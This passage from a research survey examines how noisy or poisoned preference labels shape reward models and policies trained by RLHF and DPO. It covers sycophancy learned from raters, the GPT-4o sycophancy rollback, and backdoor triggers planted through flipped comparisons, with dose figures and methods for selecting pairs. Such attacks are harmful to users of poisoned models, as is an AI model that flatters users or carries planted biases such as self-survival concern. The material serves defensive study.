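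Flipping labels on the closest calls did more harm than flipping them at random. At a dose of 30%, flips on the clearest pairs changed only slightly more of the smaller model's rankings than random flips did. Flips on the closest calls changed about twice as many, and they reduced the margin to nearly zero in both models. Wu suggests that close calls provide much of what a reward model learns from. This is plausible for correct labels, which have little effect once the model ranks a pair confidently. It doesn't explain why reversed labels on clear pairs, which produce the largest updates during training, did so little harm.

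The finding is consistent with the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, in which errors also fell mainly on close calls but did little damage. Their method reversed a close call at most about half of the time, whereas Wu reversed every one. When half of the labels on close calls are wrong, they cancel out and the model learns nothing from them, but when all of them are wrong, the model consistently learns the wrong answer. For moral feedback, it therefore matters whether raters are unsure about hard questions or confidently agree on the wrong answer.

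In Wu's best-of-N test, selection by the clean reward model raised the average score by 0.335, while selection by the model trained with 50% of labels flipped gave no gain. The clean reward model also did the scoring, so its own selections were bound to score highest. Any other reward model would have looked worse, including one trained on equally good labels from different raters. The result at 50% is still convincing, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer is better. At lower flip rates, the test probably exaggerates the harm. The scoring was also not very reliable, since the clean model agreed with the original labels on only about two thirds of the test pairs.

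Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to identify the good ones. The right order is enough for best-of-N, but in RLHF the size of the margin relative to β, the penalty on drift, matters too. In the earlier example, where a smaller margin cut the share of good answers from 88% to 69%, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 would bring it back to 88%. A developer could undo the damage this way if every margin had shrunk by the same factor. However, random flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, and with limited data they also put some answers in the wrong order. A lower β would also make the policy follow those mistakes more closely.

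### A study that found high sensitivity

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, warning that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of wrong labels can lower a policy's performance by 30 points. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model both to determine which labels were correct and to measure the win rate, which is how often the trained policy's answer beat the starting policy's.

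The 30-point loss occurred only at the highest error rates. Each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when under 30% of the labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were. The trained policy still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, and its win rate fell below half only at 50%.

This is close to what Shen and colleagues found, even though one team measured a policy's answers and the other measured a reward model's rankings. When 50% of labels are flipped at random, the labels are useless, so any measure of success must fall to the level of guessing or no improvement. If performance has barely declined when 40% are flipped, nearly all of the fall must happen between 40% and 50%. Shen and colleagues emphasise the flat part of the curve, while Gao and colleagues emphasise the steep part.

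The two teams also count errors differently. Gao and colleagues count every label that disagrees with their judge. Shen and colleagues, like Wu, count only the labels they reversed, not the errors already in the data. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong. With those errors included, the halving points of 16.3% and 32.6% become roughly 23–26% and 36–38%. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels used in practice are wrong. If so, some real datasets are already near the steep part of the curve, and a developer can't assume that another 30% would be harmless.

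### Errors that follow a pattern

Gao and colleagues found that three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same error rate. One was random, and the other two made errors more likely when the choice between answers was close. None consistently favoured a particular kind of answer, such as longer ones. Tolerance is much weaker when errors depend on some feature of the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models label flips that depend on features of the answer pair, including length, and reports that accuracy drops sharply as these flips become more common. DPO was among the methods most affected.

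*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error directly, using DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. These are the accuracies:

| Labels reversed | Random flips | Flips that depend on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the model's score by one point, while reversing 10% according to length removed almost all of its advantage over guessing. The exact figures may be unreliable, since reversing 10% by length did more damage than reversing 20% or 30%. But at every percentage tested, length-based reversals did more damage than random ones.

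The formula for random flips also works for patterned errors if one applies it separately to each kind of question. A tired rater who occasionally picks the wrong answer adds a few errors to every subject, so fewer than half the labels on each subject are wrong. But if 60% of the labels on forgotten loans come from raters who believe a debt lapses when the lender doesn't mention it, most labels on that subject are wrong, and the reward model will learn to favor answers that say the debt has lapsed.

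## The view that biases shared by honest raters do more harm

Raters who think the sister's silence cancels the debt will prefer the answer that says so whenever the question comes up. Their labels agree as closely as an attacker's do, although nobody planned it, and they may be far more numerous. Some researchers conclude that the worst corruption can arise without an attacker. Their main example is sycophancy, which they can measure on factual questions by checking whether an assistant agrees with a user's error.

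### Whether raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether a model could have learned this from human comparisons, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best.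 No feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also compared answers that agreed with a misconception to answers that corrected it, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a correction that explained why the misconception was wrong, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all 266. Each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 drafts, so the test measures resistance to unusually persuasive falsehoods, which ordinary raters may seldom see.

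There is an obvious objection to counting agreement as a bias, which is that the user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade both the validity of users' claims and how far each answer endorsed them, in three public datasets. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a site that compares models, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

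| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have only a weak preference for agreement, and that it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is only partly reassuring for moral claims, because Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more when the user's moral claim was invalid than when a factual claim was valid. The Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. Whether a shared bias exists seems to depend on who the raters are and what developers ask them to do.

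The last row also relies on a language model's judgement of which moral claims are invalid. The grader's verdicts on answers matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. This agreement doesn't show that the researchers are right about morality. They trained no models on these labels either. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims could rightly reward agreement and still teach a model that agreement is good in itself.

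### How training enlarges a mild preference

A margin of 10.6 points means that, leaving ties aside, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically how training affects a preference like this.

Suppose a user writes, "She's never mentioned the loan, so I don't owe it any more, right?" Answer A corrects the user and answer B agrees. The starting policy gives B 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer B. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these preferences gives B a reward log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than A's, so we can set A's reward to 0 and B's to 0.41.

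With β at 0.5, the ideal form of RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, w = e^(reward/β), and rescales. The weight is 1 for A and 2.25 for B, so the trained policy gives B with probability

(0.2 × 2.25) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.25) = 0.45 / 1.25 = 36%.

Agreement has risen from 20% to 36%. A smaller β lets the policy drift further, so agreement reaches 56% when β is 0.25 and 94% when β is 0.1. At 94%, the policy agrees with the user far more often than the raters would have wanted.

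The same calculation works for any number of answers. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

new rate of agreement − old rate = Cov(g, w) / average of w,

where the covariance and the average run over the starting policy's answers. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. In the example that is 0.45 − (0.2 × 1.25) = 0.20, and dividing by 1.25 gives 0.16, the increase of 16 percentage points. Agreement grows exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections.

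The covariance also equals p(1 − p) times the difference between those two average weights, where p is the starting rate of agreement. A policy that almost never agrees with the false belief therefore changes little. If it gave B 1% of the time, training with β at 0.5 would raise that rate only to 2.2%. Similarly, the brand-name attacks spread most reliably when the policy already mentioned the brand fairly often.

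When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the direction of change depends on the average reward of each kind of answer. When β is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers. A few excuses with unusually high scores could then increase agreement even if corrections scored better on average.

### Tracing the reward back to the raters

A comparison can teach a reward model to prefer agreement only if one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure bias on these mixed pairs. For each pair, P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds of choosing agreement. The loan example has one pair, and its statistic is 0.41.

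If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward if and only if the statistic is positive. If the fit is imperfect, a larger bias is needed to guarantee this result. For example, if the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs are off by two percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic above 0.22 is enough. That threshold corresponds to raters preferring agreement by about 55 to 45.

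Because the statistic averages log-odds instead of counting wins, it can be negative even when a majority favors agreement. For example, an excuse might beat nine blunt corrections by 60 to 40 but lose to a tenth, which is kind and well explained, by 99 to 1. If the policy writes the ten corrections equally often, the statistic is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. Most raters preferred the excuse in nine of the ten pairs, but gentle training would still make the policy agree less often. This gives some reason for hope about moral feedback, since a few excellent corrections can outweigh a mild preference for excuses if the policy is able to write them.

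Shapira and colleagues then looked for this reward gap in public reward models. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%, which is a high failure rate for questions with known answers.

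To test the prediction about training, the researchers split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and applied best-of-N to each group. As N grew, sycophancy increased in the group where agreement scored higher and decreased in the other. The direction isn't surprising, because a reward model tends to select the kind of answer it prefers. It is more informative that the preference carried over from one set of answers to another, since the researchers had measured it on answers from a different model. They also found more sycophancy in a policy after RLHF than in its counterpart before RLHF.

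These tests use finished reward models, so they don't establish that biased raters caused the gap. In earlier work, Sharma and colleagues measured how often an assistant repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model made this less common, while reinforcement learning during Claude 2's training made it more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so other stages of training probably contributed. Sycophancy can also increase without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

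### The proposed penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of corrections, the penalty is

λ = β log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if corrections already have the higher average weight. In the loan example, λ = 0.5 × log(2.25/1) = 0.41. This exactly cancels B's lead, and the trained policy gives B 20% of the time, as it did at the start. The researchers prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting one, this is the closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It stops training from making sycophancy worse but leaves the original 20% alone.

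They haven't tested the penalty, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, but users often only hint at what they believe, and an answer can support a belief by leaving things out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

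The developer must also know which prompts contain a false belief. For factual questions, an answer key can identify them. In the loan example, someone must first decide that the user still owes the money. If the people deciding share the user's mistake, the penalty never applies.

### Good choices that teach the wrong lesson

Raters can even teach a bias that none of them holds. A label records which answer the rater preferred but not why, and the answers often come from the model that the developers are training. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) considered the case where that model's better answers also tend to contain something undesirable. Raters will choose those answers for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour the undesirable part as well.

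The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a comparison. In 41% of the comparisons only the best answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the worst did. When Hahm and colleagues had people label answers in the same way, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

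When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher 77% of the time. After RLHF or DPO, the share of the policy's answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-N with 16 draws raised it from 20% to 60%. In further best-of-N tests, all nine of the more serious biases also spread, including sexist claims, brand promotion and concern for the model's own survival.

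Best-of-N tripled the frequency of the word "AI", from 11% to 33%, even when the answers containing it were only slightly better than those without it. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the frequency did not increase.

The comparisons caused only part of the increase in the word's use. Hahm and colleagues also tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without the word, and best-of-N still selected more answers with it, because the best answers available contained it. To isolate the effect of the comparisons, they used reward models trained on the skewed data to train two ordinary policies, in which answer quality was not linked to the word. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, much less than in the original policy.

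Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist misleading features gave little protection. Two slowed the growth of the bias but also reduced the improvement in quality. The main limitation is that Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. Such a link could plausibly arise in moral advice. If a model's warm, fluent answers tend to excuse the user from a debt and its stiff, awkward ones tend to say the debt still stands, a rater who believes in repaying debts may still choose the excuse for its tone, and correcting that rater's moral views wouldn't correct the label.

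### Faulty feedback in practice

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April and, in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

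OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data, a change to the use of memory, and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment separating the causes, so the case supports the concern about shared biases but doesn't prove that the ratings were responsible.

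Before release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reaction. A trial that measures only whether users like the answers can't detect a problem when users like wrong answers.

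Thumbs-up votes may be especially prone to this problem, since ChatGPT users vote on answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are more biased in this position, because a person who asks a question based on a mistake is likely to share it. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* had to plan a hundred or more votes for a false answer, but users who are pleased to hear that they owe nothing will cast such votes sincerely.

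A software fault can also make feedback wrong in one direction. Language models supplied the ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools, found a scoring bug in the dataset when it sorted the examples by rating, highest first. Some bad answers had the top score of 10 beside a highly negative written critique. Argilla soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

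That is far below the "nearly half" of examples in which, by Wu's account, correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer. The larger figure combines the effect of the bug with that of a new scoring method. During the repair, Argilla stopped using the overall score and instead averaged separate ratings of several qualities, and the preferred answer changed in about half of the cases. The effect of the scoring method may matter more for moral feedback, because it suggests that a reasonable change in how one adds up an answer's merits can reverse many labels even when nobody has made a mistake.

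A penalty could also teach the wrong lesson. For example, if raters mark down an assistant for admitting that it took a shortcut, training may teach it to keep taking shortcuts without admitting them.

### Whether raters would notice

If raters could explain their choices reliably, developers might find shared biases by asking them. An experiment by Wu gives some reason to doubt that they can. Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of answers each, secretly swapped four of each person's choices, and asked them to justify the choices they hadn't made. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

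The written justifications make the result less dramatic. In about 35% of all the justifications, participants described features of the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered what they liked even though they didn't report the swap. In another 21%, they praised features found only in the substituted answer. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either answer. Wu gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the 91% figure, but this treats the swaps as 200 independent observations when they came from only 50 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

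The participants also saw only one answer on the second page, whereas professional labelling tools often keep both visible. Because the swap happened after the choice, the original label was still correct. The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations are a poor check on labels. It doesn't show that the labels are biased or that raters share a bias.

Replacing people with AI judges changes the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu gave 15 language models a similar test, telling each that it had chosen the answer it had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then told it that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

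The instructions for an AI judge can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each set of criteria, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model using a judge that followed them. These models agreed inappropriately on an average of 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value.

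The researchers picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions. The 3-point difference is also small, but it grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped at 1,000.

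## Why the measured doses differ so much

Reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to make one reward model promote a chosen answer, yet other reward models still ranked most pairs correctly with 30% of their labels reversed. These results are compatible because a percentage of the whole dataset leaves out which comparisons are wrong, how many correct ones cover the same subject, and what the researchers measured.

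### Where the errors fall

A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 are about debts the lender has never mentioned. Raters preferred the answer that the debt still stands in 90% of those, so 1,800 labels favour repayment and 200 favour the excuse. A dose of 1% means flipping 1,000 labels. If the flips fall evenly across the dataset, only about 20 land on the debt comparisons, where they hardly matter. If all 1,000 land there, they reverse half of the labels and erase the preference, and 1,500 would make the reward model score the excuse higher.

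The table applies the formula for random flips to the debt question alone:

| Flips | Share of the dataset | Share of debt labels | Debt labels for repayment | Lead of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,800 (90%) | 2.20 |
| 1,000, spread evenly | 1% | 1% | 1,784 (89%) | 2.11 |
| 30,000, spread evenly | 30% | 30% | 1,320 (66%) | 0.66 |
| 1,000, all on debts | 1% | 50% | 1,000 (50%) | 0 |
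| 1,500, all on debts | 1.5% | 75% | 600 (30%) | −0.85 |

A dose of 30% leaves the right answer ahead, and a dose one twentieth the size reverses it.

Random flips are slightly inefficient because some of them correct errors. Raters who sincerely believe the debt has lapsed never correct errors, because they always choose the excuse. If 800 labels change from the right answer to the wrong one, the labels are evenly split, and if 1,600 change, 90% of them favor the excuse. By the same arithmetic, 300 such errors, or 0.3% of the dataset, could erase a 90% preference on any question with up to 750 comparisons.

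If the dataset grows to a million comparisons and the new ones are all about recipes and computer code, 800 errors still erase the preference about debts, although they are now only 0.08% of the data. If the new comparisons instead cover debts in the same proportion as before, the dataset has 20,000 on that question, and erasing the preference takes 8,000 errors, which is again 0.8% of the data. The number of errors needed therefore stays the same when the extra data are about other topics, but grows in proportion to the dataset when debts keep their share of it.

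This example assumes that nothing else in the data affects the debt question. A real reward model would also learn something about debts from comparisons about promises or borrowed books, so changing its preference might take more errors.

### Whether the correct labels push back

The errors about debts had to outnumber correct labels on the same question. Clean data do less to counteract planted content that they rarely cover, such as a brand name that ordinary answers seldom mention or a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain.

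Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, measured how much difference a trigger makes. They used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on 42,537 comparisons from the part of HH-RLHF about harmful requests. In some runs they reversed labels and also added a trigger to the prompts concerned, and in others they only reversed labels. They either picked the pairs at random or selected those on which a cleanly trained policy most strongly favoured the correct answer. The two doses in each row of this table had about the same effect:

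| | Selected pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 0.5% | 4–5% |
| Without a trigger | 25% | 50% |

The doses in one study therefore range from 0.5% to 50%. The two rows don't represent equal harm, and the doses understate the difference between them, because even random pairs with a trigger did more damage than selected pairs without one.

The 0.5% figure, about 212 comparisons, depends on how the pairs were selected. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model trained with 0.5% selected pairs scored 3.42. With 0.5% random pairs it scored 2.26, and it took 4% random pairs to reach 3.43. After only two passes, the scores for selected and random pairs at 0.5% differed by just 0.1. The best pairs to select for Llama also had almost no overlap with the best pairs for the other two models. Raters who make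 honest mistakes can't choose their errors this way, so the results for random pairs are a better guide to the effect those errors might have.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that selecting pairs the clean policy separated strongly was very effective, which seems to conflict with Wu's finding that flips on close calls did the most damage. But Wu counted how many rankings changed in a reward model, while Pathmanathan and colleagues judged what a policy wrote.

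Fu and colleagues' results also suggest that clean data counteract corrupted data. In Llama-3-8B, the out-of-place trigger word raised mentions of Tesla by 97 percentage points, while "please" raised them by only 7. People often write "please" in ordinary prompts, so many clean comparisons probably paired the word with answers that had nothing to do with Tesla. In Qwen-1.5-14B, "please" added only 3 points, compared with 65 for the ordinary question used as the main trigger. A trigger's rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a smiley, presumably uncommon in these prompts, added only 5 points in Llama-3-8B.

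A subject can also work like a trigger. If nearly everyone who labels the comparisons about debts makes the same mistake, the clean comparisons on other subjects do little to keep the reward model from learning it.

### Number or share

The strongest evidence that the number of corrupted examples can matter more than their share comes from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text, which taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

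The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and this made little difference. Larger models learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution across sizes, but that wouldn't explain why the amount of text mattered so little when the size stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so more of it does little to contradict what the model learned. In a separate experiment, though, further training on clean text slowly weakened a model's learned habit of switching from English to German after a trigger.

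Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, but they didn't test preference comparisons. The closest result for preferences is from Hillel and colleagues, who found that 100 malicious votes still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones, but those votes were on single answers and the dataset was small. Fu and colleagues and Pathmanathan and colleagues changed the number and the share of corrupted pairs together, so their results can't separate the two effects. For preferences, the number of corrupted pairs needed could plausibly stay constant whenever the clean comparisons don't bear on what the corrupted pairs teach. Testing this would require adding clean pairs while keeping the corrupted ones fixed.

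Even the number of corrupted examples can mislead if they are too alike. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to judge the sentiment of short texts, and planted examples that labelled any text about AI as negative. With 100 separately written examples among 10,000, the model called at least 99% of new, non-negative texts about AI negative. With 200 examples made by repeating or rephrasing 50 originals, it did so less than 8% of the time. The researchers think the greater variety of the 100 examples helped the model to generalise. A mistaken view about debts might likewise spread further through labels on a hundred different family stories than through two hundred labels on one story.

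### What counts as success

The 0.3% result was about the ranking of a single answer, and the 30% results were about accuracy over thousands of pairs. The same reward model could produce both findings. Suppose 1,600 errors make it prefer the excuse about forgotten debts, and a researcher tests it on clean labels. Its accuracy on debts falls from 90% to 10%, but debts make up only 2% of the test, so overall accuracy drops by 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would call the model robust and miss that most of its rankings on debts had reversed.

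A larger gap can open between what a model prefers and what it writes. Wu, Hong and colleagues also trained two models with DPO on HH-RLHF data in which 10% of the pairs were planted. In these pairs, the winning answer expressed a negative view of AI that the user hadn't asked for, and the losing answer gave similar information without the criticism. The researchers then measured two things:

| | Pythia-2.8B before | Pythia-2.8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
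|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs in which the model finds the critical answer more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that the model answers critically | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the planted preference almost perfectly, but it changed their behaviour much less. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO rewards a difference between two answers. Suppose training raises a policy's chance of giving a critical answer from 0.1% to 0.2% and lowers its chance of giving the neutral counterpart from 1% to 0.1%. The critical answer would then be twice as likely as the neutral one, so the policy would pass the preference test, but it would still give that answer only once in 500 replies.

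The table somewhat exaggerates the gap between preferring and writing. The top row uses pairs from training and the bottom row uses new prompts, so part of the difference may come from a failure to generalise. Testing the preference on new pairs would have separated the two explanations. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. Still, anyone who looked only at the models' preferences would have greatly overestimated how often the models criticise AI. The same could happen with moral feedback if a policy learned to rank an excuse above a correction but seldom wrote excuses.

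### How much the training method matters

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than RLHF because corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO, while earlier work by Rando and Tramèr needed 3–4% for RLHF. Their own results only partly support this. DPO also needed 4–5% when the pairs were chosen at random, so most of the reduction comes from selecting the pairs. Rando and Tramèr's results do give the conclusion some support, since selecting the pairs with the largest reward gaps didn't help in RLHF.

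Several groups have used corrupted feedback to plant hidden triggers for harmful behaviour. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that DPO was easier to corrupt this way than RLHF. One plausible reason is that DPO trains the policy directly on the planted answers, while the reward model in RLHF can reward only what the policy already writes.

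Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods, using Llama-2-7B and flips that lowered either the helpfulness or the harmlessness of answers when a trigger was present. A separate reward model scored the answers. The table gives the fall in its scores, in points, and how far the helpfulness score moved from that of a clean model when there was no trigger:

| Method | Fall in helpfulness | Fall in harmlessness | Change in helpfulness without the trigger |
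|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Noise-robust DPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |

IPO resisted the attack best. It trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of rewarding larger and larger gaps, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this reduces overfitting to individual pairs. But its behaviour without the trigger also changed the most, so a developer who chose it for safety might get a smaller fall on triggered prompts but a larger change on all other prompts.

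Noise-robust DPO is the method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan that corrects for random flips, and it was hardly safer than ordinary DPO. The formula for random flips shows why. If a share e of labels is reversed at random, the true preference is

p = ½ + (observed probability − ½) / (1 − 2e).

The correction moves every preference further from 50%. In the debt example, 1,500 of 100,000 comparisons are flipped, so e is 1.5%, and 30% of the debt labels still favour repayment. The corrected estimate is ½ − 0.2/0.97, or 29.4%, which is slightly further from the truth. A method designed for evenly spread errors can't undo errors that fall on one question, because they look the same in the data as a genuine preference.

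### What the theory proves

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain mathematically how the effects of flipped labels add up in DPO. As in a reward model, a label pushes harder when the model gives it a lower probability. In the earlier example, a correct label pushed with strength 0.12 and a reversed one with strength 0.88 in the opposite direction, so reversing the label changes the push by 1. If the model gives both labels equal probability, each pushes with strength 0.5, and the change is again 1. Reversing a given label therefore has the same effect on the total push whatever probability the model currently gives it.

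To make training settle on a chosen policy, an attacker has to cancel the pull that the clean data would exert on that policy. If g is the size of this pull, Yang and colleagues prove that

number of flips ≥ g / (2β),

because no single flip can change the total by more than 2β. The debt example shows how this works. When a model is undecided between repayment and the excuse, 1,800 labels pull towards repayment with strength 0.5 and 200 pull away from it with strength 0.5. The net pull is 800, and each flip changes it by 1, so it takes 800 flips to hold the model there, the same number as before. Clean comparisons that have nothing to do with debts add nothing to this pull, which is why adding them doesn't protect the preference.

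In this formula, a lower β weakens both the effect of each flip and the pull of the correct labels. In experiments, however, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made their attack more effective, because the policy could move further from where it started.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. The conditions depend on how far the flips push in the same direction. If 100 flips each have an effect of size 1 and all push the same way, their combined effect is 100. If their directions are unrelated, the combined effect is √100, or 10. If any two directions overlap by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is at most about 33. Errors that share a principle can therefore do more damage than careless ones.

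These proofs assume a log-linear policy, in which fixed features describe each answer and training adjusts only their weights. A full language model also changes its features as it learns, so the effect of a flip depends on the model's current state. The experiments are also small, with 50 and 401 comparisons. The researchers reversed 7 or 10 labels, used the result as the target, and tested whether their algorithms could find the same labels. This tests the algorithms but does not estimate the dose a language model would tolerate.

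Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* how many new comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to produce a chosen policy. They assume simple models based on fixed features, and an attacker who knows the dataset and the training method and can write a pair of answers that differ in any desired way.

For both RLHF and DPO, they prove that a number of added comparisons proportional to the clean data is always enough. In one of their bounds for RLHF, if the target reward model keeps every score between −1 and 1, that number can exceed seven added comparisons for each clean one. Real attacks have succeeded with a few percent. The guaranteed number is so much higher because it has to cover the worst case, in which all the clean comparisons work against the attacker.

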